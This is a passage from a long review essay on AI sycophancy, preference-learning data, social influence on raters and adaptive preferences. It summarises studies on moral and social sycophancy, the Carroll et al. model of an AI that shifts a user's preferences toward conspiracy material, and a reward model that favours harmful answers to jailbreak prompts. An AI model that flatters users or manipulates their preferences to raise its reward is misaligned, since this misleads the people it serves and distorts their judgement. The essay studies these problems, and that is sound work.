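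These tests ran between March and September 2025, and newer models may do better. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

### Do raters reward it?

Cheng and colleagues then looked for a cause in the data that developers use for preference learning. Among answers to 1,445 requests for advice in three datasets, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user and 58% were indirect, compared with 33% and 54% of the rejected ones. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, preferred answers were again slightly more likely to validate the user (5% against 4%) and more likely to be indirect (47% against 41%). Neither test found a significant difference in how often preferred and rejected answers accepted the user's framing.

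These differences are tiny compared with the 50-point gap between models and people, but training can magnify them. If whether one answer validates the user is unrelated to whether the other does, rates of 38% and 33% mean that the validating answer wins about 55% of the pairs in which only one validates. That is a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.22. Now suppose that a language model starts out validating users a third of the time, and that validation affects nothing else in its score. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from its starting point, the best policy for the model to learn is

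new odds of validating = old odds × e^(gap/β)

When β is 0.1, the odds that the model validates a user rise ninefold, from 1:2 to about 9:2. A slight preference for validation among raters would therefore produce a model that validates users 82% of the time.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, object that agreeing with a user is often correct. They count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. For 41,783 examples from three datasets, an AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable.

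| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Paid raters imagining that they wrote the request | Visitors to a public website, using their own prompts | Raters in five countries, comparing answers that differ in values |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

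In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement was stronger when users seemed closed to disagreement. When more was at stake for the user, this preference roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena but nearly vanished in HH-RLHF.

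The figure of 23.4 is what a theory of face would predict. Some Chatbot Arena visitors ask about their own quarrels and are in the wrong, and they have more face to lose than a paid rater pretending to be them. But the datasets contain different questions, and Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models, so the more agreeable answer may also be better written. A cleaner test would be to show the same pairs of answers to the people who asked for advice and to strangers.

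Both studies found that preferred answers are slightly more affirming on average. Comparison data can therefore teach a model some social sycophancy, as it did in PRISM-X, but neither study shows that raters want agreement regardless of what they said. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn sycophancy even from sensible raters. If most claims in the data are valid, raters will reward agreement because it is correct, and the model may then agree with invalid claims too.

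Developers can also add to the pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge reward a small model for values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen as likely to encourage agreement. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement ended up about 3 points higher than when the judge's instructions played those values down. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by 7 points.

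### What affirming answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing model felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, the researchers told some readers that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Readers who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it affected their judgement just as much.

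The harm the endorsing model did in the real conflicts is hard to judge because nobody established who was right, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral model, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral model because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

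The quality ratings show a more general problem for preference learning. People rated the model after it had told them they were right. Those it had convinced would find its answers accurate, so their ratings partly measured how persuasive the model had been.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. They made the neutral model by removing affirming language from its answers. Participants with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 conversations over three weeks. Those with the affirming AI reported being less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they didn't spend less time with others.

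Satisfaction probably fell because people's standard of comparison had risen, not because their friends and families had become worse company. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the affirming group. This smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. If this explanation is right, the AI had joined these users' reference group, much as people can become less satisfied with an adequate salary when they have a better-paid colleague.

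The drop was small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory. The affirming AI had no significant effect on how understood people felt by others or on their intellectual humility. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an affirming AI didn't make them blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI did. This suggests that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving model, although blaming someone less isn't the same as being willing to apologise to them.

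When 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say its advice was useful. Yet in a separate survey, people said they valued understanding and recognition much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Training on the survey answers would therefore produce a different assistant than training on the choices.

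### When training changes the preferences it learns from

These results could form a feedback loop. Raters slightly favour affirming answers, training makes such answers more common, and people who receive them for weeks find human company less satisfying. If those people then prefer affirmation even more strongly, their ratings will push the next model further towards it. The last step is a guess, because Ibrahim and colleagues measured whom people would turn to for advice over the three weeks, but not whether their taste in answers changed.

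In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally explain why an AI might drive such a loop. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which an agent acts, the situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ.

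In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates the idea and scores it at −100, but seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores seeing more of it at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and there are ten rounds.

| | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|
| **Each round scored by Bob as he is at that moment** | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
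| **Every round scored by the original Bob** | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 |

An AI that maximises the first total will convert Bob and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click comes from a user the system has already shaped. This can happen without any intention to manipulate, because converting Bob is the policy with the highest score.

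Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the developer learned his preferences, the AI would show him conspiracy material forever, even though he would lose interest if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They compare eight objectives and find that each one either encourages undesirable influence or makes the AI so cautious that it often does nothing.

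We can't tell from the numbers which Bob the AI should listen to. If the example involved piano lessons for a child who hates them at first and later loves them, instead of conspiracy theories, the table could stay the same, but many parents would choose the left-hand column. As Carroll and colleagues note, retelling a case without changing its mathematics can make influence look desirable, so the choice of objective has to rest on something besides the reward functions.

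### Constructive Alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose limits on how. They start from the claims that preferences have layers, from passing urges to lasting values, that preferences change over time, and that people form them through interaction, including with AI. They conclude that an AI should try to improve a person's wellbeing over the whole course of their interaction, within five constraints.

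1. It should not set the person's layers of preference against one another, for example by encouraging so much work that they neglect the family they are working for.
2. The person should not reject the result when they look back.
3. The AI should not shift their preferences too far or too fast.
4. It should not add to the factual errors behind their preferences.
5. When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

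Bob shows why the second constraint needs the third. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he looks back on his conversion with approval. The third constraint compares his preferences at each time t with what they would have been under some baseline:

Δ(t) = distance between his expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline

The sum of Δ(t) over time must stay below a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a limit δ.

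This formula has odd consequences. A taste for novels that shifts someone's preferences by 0.1 for 50 weeks uses 5 units of the budget, while an obsession that shifts them by 0.5 for four weeks uses only 2. Because the formula compares expected preferences, an AI equally likely to push a user to either political extreme could score zero.

The baseline is harder to fix. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change. They have not tested the proposal on people, and they leave others to specify the distance measure, the budget and the layers, so for now it is a useful list of what a designer would have to decide.

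### All company changes people

Kanwal and Tran write that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". Friends introduce each other to music, teachers try to make pupils care about history, and anyone who gives good advice hopes it will change what the listener wants to do. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, people were more willing to apologise after responses from the disapproving model than from the endorsing one, and people took even neutral replies as approval. A rule against influencing users would therefore forbid every answer a chatbot could give.

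This reply answers the objection that an AI influences people at all, but it doesn't defend any particular influence. A friend who takes your side in a quarrel may have to face the other person next week, which Cheng and colleagues suggest is one reason friends give more balanced advice than the affirming chatbot does. Friends also disagree with one another, while a single model can push millions of people in the same direction. Deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate requires criteria that we can't get from a record of users' approval.

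*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to give a model some of a friend's restraint. The model lists the people a user's actions would affect, simulates whether each would accept a given answer, and is trained on the answers that none of them rejects. The method cut the rate at which a model endorsed plans to cause harm from 34.4% to 3.4%, and the rate at which it told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault from 62.9% to 26.6%. Because the model only simulates the affected people's reactions, it may be wrong about what they would accept. A model trained this way would still influence its users, but more often towards the people they had quarrelled with.

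## What comparison data can reveal when social context is missing

Preference datasets seldom record the social circumstances in which raters made their choices. Better statistical methods can make up for some of this missing information. In other cases, two different accounts of the same people fit the data equally well, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help tell them apart.

### Two settings, one score

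Suppose an assistant drafts messages in three styles: joking (A), friendly (B) and formal (C). When raters imagine writing to a friend, they rank the drafts A, B, C from best to worst. When they imagine writing to a colleague, they rank them B, C, A. In the dataset, 60% of the comparisons are for messages to friends and 40% are for messages to colleagues, but the recipient isn't recorded.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Sum |
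|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (joking)** | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| **B (friendly)** | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| **C (formal)** | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so it would win a majority vote against either. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives B the highest score, 1.55, against 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that raters will choose B over A 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time.

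Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled preference learning works this way in general. If the data covers every pair equally often, the learned scores rank the options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each one wins. (The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks them.)

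B's victory depends on C, even though everyone ranks C below B. Without C, raters would compare only A and B, and A would win. The result also depends on how often raters see each pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no set of scores fits the data exactly, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If raters compared A with B more than twice as often as either of the other pairs, A would get the highest score. An engineer's choice of which pairs to show could therefore determine whether the assistant jokes.

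B might still be a sensible compromise, because it comes first or second in both settings. If each step down a ranking loses the same amount of utility, B is better on average. But raters would make the same choices if a joke to a friend were worth 10 and every other difference were worth 1 or 2, and A would then be far better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these, no matter how many it has.

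The same person can want to joke with friends but not with colleagues, so the preferences in this case don't conflict. An assistant that knew the recipient could write A for friends and B for colleagues, and every rater would get their first choice.

### When a majority outvotes a stronger need

Sometimes people's interests conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges and can mention Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of its users are well off and find this information slightly annoying, a loss of 1, while the other 20% gain 20 from it. Mentioning the grants is worth 3.2 per user on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Each comparison counts the same, however much the person needs the answer they chose. This also limits the influence of people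 with extreme tastes, which can be good.

If hidden context acts like ordinary noise, shifting the value of each option independently and by amounts drawn from the same distribution, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average utility. But social context often shifts some options more than others. For example, writing to a colleague greatly lowers the value of a joke but barely lowers that of a formal draft.

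The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to answer strategically. Those who want the joking draft for their friends could claim to prefer C to B, which lowers B's score. If slightly more than a third of them did this, A would come first. Strategic answering differs from preference falsification because it needs no audience. The rater only has to care how the model turns out and have some idea of how others will answer. It is therefore more likely from campaigners rating a public chatbot than from contractors paid by the hour.

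A rater's state of mind could be hidden context too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress changes which answers raters reward. Suppose a rested rater prefers a direct answer to a comforting one by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and a strained rater prefers the comforting one by 1. If 30% of the comparisons come from strained raters, the model scores the direct answer 0.37 higher. If 60% do, it scores the comforting answer 0.19 higher. Hiring more raters wouldn't change either figure if they worked under the same conditions.

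This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test it but have not measured an effect. They also note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and that there is much less evidence about people who compare answers.

### Learning a spread as well as a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

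P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, much like the logistic curve. A wide range for an answer suggests that its value depends on something unrecorded. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers)

An r² near 1 means that the answers themselves explain most of the variation in scores.

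The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, where raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 0.53 when the researchers combined the two without marking which was which. The drop shows that the method can detect that raters followed different instructions, even when the data doesn't record them.

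The new method can also make a reward model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. A version of the new method that ranked each answer by the bottom 1% of its range did so for 13%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. Ranking answers by their average scores instead gave a rate of 32%, so the improvement came from ranking answers cautiously and not from a better fit to the data.

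In the example of the three drafts, scores can match every win rate in the table if A scores 4 with a probability of 60% and 1 otherwise, while B always scores 3 and C always scores 2. The developer would learn that the value of the joking draft depends on something missing from the data, but not that it depends on the recipient. Raters with different senses of humour, or raters who change their minds from day to day, would produce the same result. A cautious assistant would stop joking altogether, so people writing to friends would get their second choice. It would do better to ask who the message is for.

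Asking raters to rank three answers would provide more information than asking them to compare two. Suppose every pair of answers splits the raters evenly. Half of them might rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or everyone might be answering at random. Pairwise totals can't distinguish these possibilities, but in the first case only two of the six possible rankings would appear. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for three-way comparisons when raters differ in unrecorded ways, and their subtitle calls such comparisons a necessity.

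### Why do friends choose alike?

Hidden context can also include other people. If two friends like the same answers, one may have influenced the other, or they may have become friends because they already had similar tastes. Or they may go to the same school, where everyone talks in the style of those answers.

Suppose one town assigns friends at random, and in 60% of friendships one person copies the other's choice between two equally popular styles. The remaining friends match half the time by chance, so 80% of friends match overall. In another town nobody copies anyone, but people seek friends who share their taste, and 80% of friends match there too. A survey of who chose what would give identical results in both towns. But if an assistant persuaded one person to switch styles, the change would often spread to a friend in the first town and never in the second.

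In economics, identification is the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would look the same. Rawat describes it as the defining challenge for economists who work with observed choices, partly because people sort themselves into situations rather than being assigned at random.

The economist Charles Manski showed in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) that the problem can remain even when nobody chooses their friends. A simple version of Manski's model is

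yᵢ = α + βȳ + γx̄ + ηxᵢ + uᵢ

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yᵢ | Person i's preference | How much she likes joking replies |
| ȳ | The average preference in her group | How much her group likes them |
| xᵢ | A characteristic of hers | Hours she spends online each day |
| x̄ | The group's average for that characteristic | Hours her group spends online |
| uᵢ | Everything else | A teacher who makes jokes |

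α is a constant. β measures how far the group's preferences affect hers, γ measures the effect of the group's characteristics, and η that of her own. If the other influences average out to zero, taking the average of both sides gives

ȳ = (α + (γ + η)x̄) / (1 − β)

The group's average preference is therefore completely determined by its average hours online. Substituting this into the original equation gives

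yᵢ = α/(1 − β) + [(γ + βη)/(1 − β)]x̄ + ηxᵢ + uᵢ

The data reveals η and the quantity in square brackets, but not β and γ separately. Suppose η and the bracketed quantity both equal 1. One possibility is that β is 0.5 and γ is 0, so people adopt some of their friends' taste. Another possibility is that β is 0 and γ is 1, so friends who are often online expose them to more jokes, whatever those friends like.

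These explanations imply different effects for an assistant that changes people's tastes. If the assistant directly raises everyone's liking for jokes by 1 point, the average rises by 1 when β is 0. When β is 0.5, each person's change also affects the others, so the average rises by 2. Manski called the difficulty of distinguishing these explanations the reflection problem, because someone watching a person and their mirror image move together can't tell from the movements alone which one causes the other.

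Knowing who chose first is limited evidence of influence, because the earlier person may simply discover things sooner. Random assignment, which Music Lab used, works better. The structure of a network can also help. If Ana knows Ben and Ben knows Carla, but Ana and Carla have no contact, then Carla's characteristics can affect Ana only through Ben. The economists Yann Bramoullé, Habiba Djebbari and Bernard Fortin showed in 2009 how to use missing links like the one between Ana and Carla to separate β from γ. The method doesn't work if people choose their friends for unrecorded reasons that also affect their tastes.

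Companies train chatbots on raters' comparisons of responses. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, the raters shared a chat room and often agreed. Such raters may agree because they have similar judgement, have read the same instructions or have adopted a confident colleague's opinion. If a dataset doesn't record their conversations, we can't tell from it how many independent opinions it contains.

### Working back from public votes

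Sometimes a group can measure influence directly by asking people to vote both publicly and privately. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called Social Bayesian Optimization. One example is a committee choosing where to hold a conference, when a sponsor or the chair may sway the others.

In their model, each person's public utility is a weighted average of everyone's private utilities. In matrix form this is v = Au, where u lists the private utilities, v lists the public ones and each row of A contains one person's weights. For an influencer (person 1) and a follower (person 2), they use

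v₁ = 0.9u₁ + 0.1u₂

v₂ = 0.6u₁ + 0.4u₂

Suppose each utility measures how much better a person thinks Rio is than Tokyo. In private, the influencer prefers Rio by 1 and the follower prefers Tokyo by 1, so u is (1, −1). The public utilities are then (0.8, 0.2), so both people appear to prefer Rio. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the follower votes for Rio 55% of the time in public but only 27% of the time in private.

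Anyone who knows A can reverse the calculation:

u₁ = (0.4v₁ − 0.1v₂) / 0.3

u₂ = (0.9v₂ − 0.6v₁) / 0.3

Substituting 0.8 and 0.2 recovers 1 and −1, so the facilitator learns that the committee is evenly divided, though both members seemed to favour Rio.

The calculation also magnifies errors. If the facilitator overestimates the follower's public utility by 0.1, the estimate of her private utility is wrong by 0.3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the follower, the error would be 0.9. Adachi and colleagues state that the magnification can't exceed the number of people, but it does in their own two-person example. The more closely people follow the same leader, the more precisely the facilitator has to measure their public votes.

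### Why the committee needs private votes

Adachi and colleagues call a rule for combining votes "groupthink-proof" if, without any information about the pattern of influence A, it always picks the same option from the public utilities as it would from the private ones. They prove that no such rule exists unless everybody privately has the same favourite.

To prove this, suppose a groupthink-proof rule exists. If everyone in the group publicly adopted the first member's utilities, that member's favourite would be everyone's public favourite, so the rule would have to pick it. If everyone adopted the second member's utilities instead, the rule would have to pick the second member's favourite. But the private utilities are the same in both cases, so the rule has to pick the same option both times, which means the two members have the same favourite. The same argument works for every pair of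 members, so they must all have the same favourite.

Social Bayesian Optimization avoids this problem by estimating A. A show of hands takes much less effort than one-to-one interviews, so the algorithm uses public votes at every step and adds private ones only while its estimates are still too uncertain. At each step it compares the last option with the one that could plausibly improve on it most. Once it has a good estimate of A, it can rely mostly on public votes, using the estimate to correct them.

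This reduces the number of interviews needed because influence is easier to learn than taste. The influence matrix A contains one number for each pair of people, whereas a utility function covers every possible option. In Adachi and colleagues' worst-case analysis, halving the error takes four times as many private votes for A and 16 times as many for the utilities. On tasks such as agreeing on a room temperature and planning travel, the method needed fewer private votes to find good options than other methods that used private votes.

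Some patterns of influence still cannot be reversed. If two people each give equal weight to the other's utilities and their own, private utilities of (1, −1) and (5, −5) both become (0, 0) in public. The weights in A also cannot be learned from a group whose members always agree in private, because every set of weights then produces the same public votes. A must also stay constant, whereas the pressure in Kuran's model grows as more people take a side. Adachi and colleagues suggest extensions for groups in which the minority gives in to the majority, but they have not yet worked out how well these would perform.

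### If there is nothing underneath

The calculation assumes that u exists. Suppose the follower had never thought about either city before the meeting, and came to like Rio a little as the influencer described it. Her 0.2 for Rio is then the only preference she has. The formula still returns −1, but this number doesn't describe anything she has ever wanted. Interviewing her in private wouldn't solve this, because she might make up an answer on the spot, and the algorithm would treat it as what she really thinks.

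Another member may sit on the committee to represent students. In the meeting she wants whichever city students can afford, but for herself she would rather go to Rio. Both preferences are real, one for each role. If an interviewer asks her privately which city she would like to visit, her public vote will look like a distortion of what she wants. Correcting for the meeting's influence would then remove the students' interests, which she is on the committee to represent.

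The same formula can also describe someone who cares about other people. The follower may give a weight of 0.6 to the influencer's interests because he has to travel with a small child and she wants to make the trip easier for him. Her public vote is then sincere, and reversing the calculation would remove her generosity from the estimate. Private votes can help distinguish generosity from social pressure, since a generous colleague should vote the same way when nobody is watching. Adachi and colleagues also accept that influence can be good, for example when it clears up confusion. Their method can also run in the other direction, estimating what people would say after discussion from what they say on their own.

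### Does every answer contain a preference?

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether raters' answers express preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse in which many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They divide raters' answers into four types. In each example below, one rater scored the same chatbot reply out of 100 more than once.

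| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | A normal reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
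| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrections scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. Developers can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the answers, or ask several questions about the same value. None of these tests would reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, because both raters can be perfectly consistent.

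Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and one case as a genuine preference. These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings. They also classified the cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that every inconsistent rating of a greeting counted as a non-attitude.

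The scores for "Hello" may also depend on the other answers shown, since PRISM's raters saw several models' answers at once. A rater might score an ordinary greeting 10 next to three charming ones and 100 next to three that made no sense. If so, the rater had a stable preference for better greetings, and the missing context was the other answers on the screen.

### What the 18.6% means

In their best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot would be. This changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. Consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the others, so the inconsistency wasn't just random noise around a shared opinion.

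But the study labeled raters "inconsistent" without asking anyone the same question twice. It grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. It then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

Suppose a theme contains five requests of increasing severity. One rater gives all of them 95, and another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If their scores vary equally across other themes, the second rater has the higher ratio. Yet she may give the same scores next month, and she has paid more attention to the differences between the requests. The measure may also favour severe raters, because scores near the top of the scale have little room to vary. This could explain some of the 13 points.

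The verdicts also depended on which raters took part. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority view. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Since both halves changed verdicts, some of the changes may come from using a different group of people. Dividing the raters in half at random would show how many changes to expect by chance. The researchers say it is still unclear whether filtering raters by consistency improves a reward model.

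The paper's results from reworded questions are better evidence. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But raters on average scored one wording of the reactor request 15 points higher, so as a group they may have seen a difference that the researchers didn't.

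### Would the tests discard people with several roles?

A rater who gives different answers in different roles could easily fail a consistency test. Suppose she answers as a user on Monday and as a citizen on Friday, and the change in role changes her answers to half of the repeated questions. She agrees with herself 50% of the time, as someone tossing a coin would on average. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that raters near 50% are probably producing non-attitudes, and they propose, among other things, giving such raters less weight in training.

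Repeating some questions in the same role and others in a different role would tell these raters apart.

| | Agreement in the same role | Agreement across roles |
|---|---|---|
| **Tosses a coin** | 50% | 50% |
| **Has the same preference in every role** | 100% | 100% |
| **Has a different preference in each role, on half the questions** | 100% | 50% |

Real raters also make mistakes, so the figures would be less tidy, but the third rater would still stand out.

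Ghafouri and colleagues could reply that a change of role changes the question. Their tests apply only to versions of a question with the same meaning, and "Would you want this excuse?" doesn't mean the same as "Should chatbots write excuses for everyone?" This is a fair defence of the theory, but developers can apply it only if they know which question the rater was answering. When the instructions leave the role unclear, a change of role will register as a lack of preference. The tests would also be most likely to remove people whose roles conflict, such as a nurse who judges medical advice differently as a professional and as a patient.

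### What developers would have to record

A few additions to preference datasets would separate many of the cases above.

| What to record or collect | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| An anonymous ID for each rater | One person wavering from several people disagreeing |
| The role and setting in which the rater answered | A change of role from a change of mind |
| Repeated questions, within and across roles | A role-dependent preference from no preference |
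| Some rankings of three or more answers | Opposed groups from random answers |
| Every answer on the screen, and the order | A view of one answer from a view of the whole set |
| How often each pair appeared, and why | A popular answer from one that had easy opponents |
| Who could see the choice, with some choices private | A private preference from a public one |
| Contact between raters, and any votes they saw | Influence from similarity |
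| Hours worked, breaks and earlier material | A lasting preference from the effects of strain |
| A "no preference" option | A weak preference from a forced answer |

To check consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's questions, with at least 20 other questions in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. Checking each rater in two roles would take more repetitions, because the researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated questions to judge one person's consistency.

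Recording the social context helps only if it varies. If every rater answers as an employee, the data can't show what they would want as users. Developers would have to randomly assign roles, audiences and sets of answers for at least part of the data. Otherwise, the people who answer in private may already differ from those who answer in public, and developers couldn't tell whether the audience affected their choices.

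Detailed records can also create the pressure they are meant to detect. If a rater knows that her employer logs her breaks, conversations and changes of mind, she has more reason to give safe answers. A company could reduce this risk by collecting the most intrusive details only from a small random group of volunteers and having an outside organisation hold the data. It could also check whether the volunteers answer differently from everyone else.

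## Which socially formed preferences should count

A developer whose dataset recorded every role, audience and friendship would still have to decide which preferences to act on. In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also that putting up with it was part of being a wife. If she had asked an AI assistant how to avoid annoying her husband, the assistant would have had to decide whether to help with only that request, even with complete information about her circumstances.

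The argument for doing something more goes roughly like this:

1. A person's preference deserves weight because it expresses their own view of what is good for them.
2. A preference that pressure or deprivation has produced does not express their own view.
3. An AI should therefore not act on such a preference just because the person has it.

However, other people helped to produce all of Vasanti's preferences. Her later belief that she had a right not to be beaten also came from others. If social causes are enough to disqualify a preference, an assistant has no preferences left to act on. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so it can't help here. The argument needs a test that distinguishes pressure and deprivation from ordinary upbringing.

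### How the preference arose

Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), which first appeared in 1983, starts from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If all that matters is whether the fox gets what he wants, keeping the grapes from him does no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason to keep them from him. Elster calls preferences formed in this way adaptive preferences.

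Elster objects to the process that forms the preference, because it works without the person's awareness or control. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less is not like the fox, and neither is someone who tried the grapes and disliked them. As a practical check, Elster argues that if a person wants to do something and is free to do it or not, necessity can't have shaped the wish.

Nussbaum objects that this test excludes too many preferences. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people with such ambitions drop them and are better off for it. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes two changes that the fable of the fox and the grapes treats as one. The fox might stop wanting the grapes, which is sensible if wanting them only makes him miserable. Or he might come to believe, mistakenly, that the grapes are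 bad, which could give him a reason to keep them from other foxes that he would not have if he had only stopped wanting them.

A bad origin doesn't always discredit a preference. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult, free of her parents, she loves the game. If an assistant refused to book her a court because her parents had forced her to play, it would wrong her again.

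### Whether it accepts too little

Amartya Sen and Nussbaum look mainly at what people have come to accept. One of Sen's examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Among widowers, 45.6% described their health as ill or indifferent. Among widows only 2.5% did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. A government that helped whoever complained most would have helped the men. (Some of the widows may have felt ill and thought it improper to say so. That would be preference falsification, but the government would make the same mistake.)

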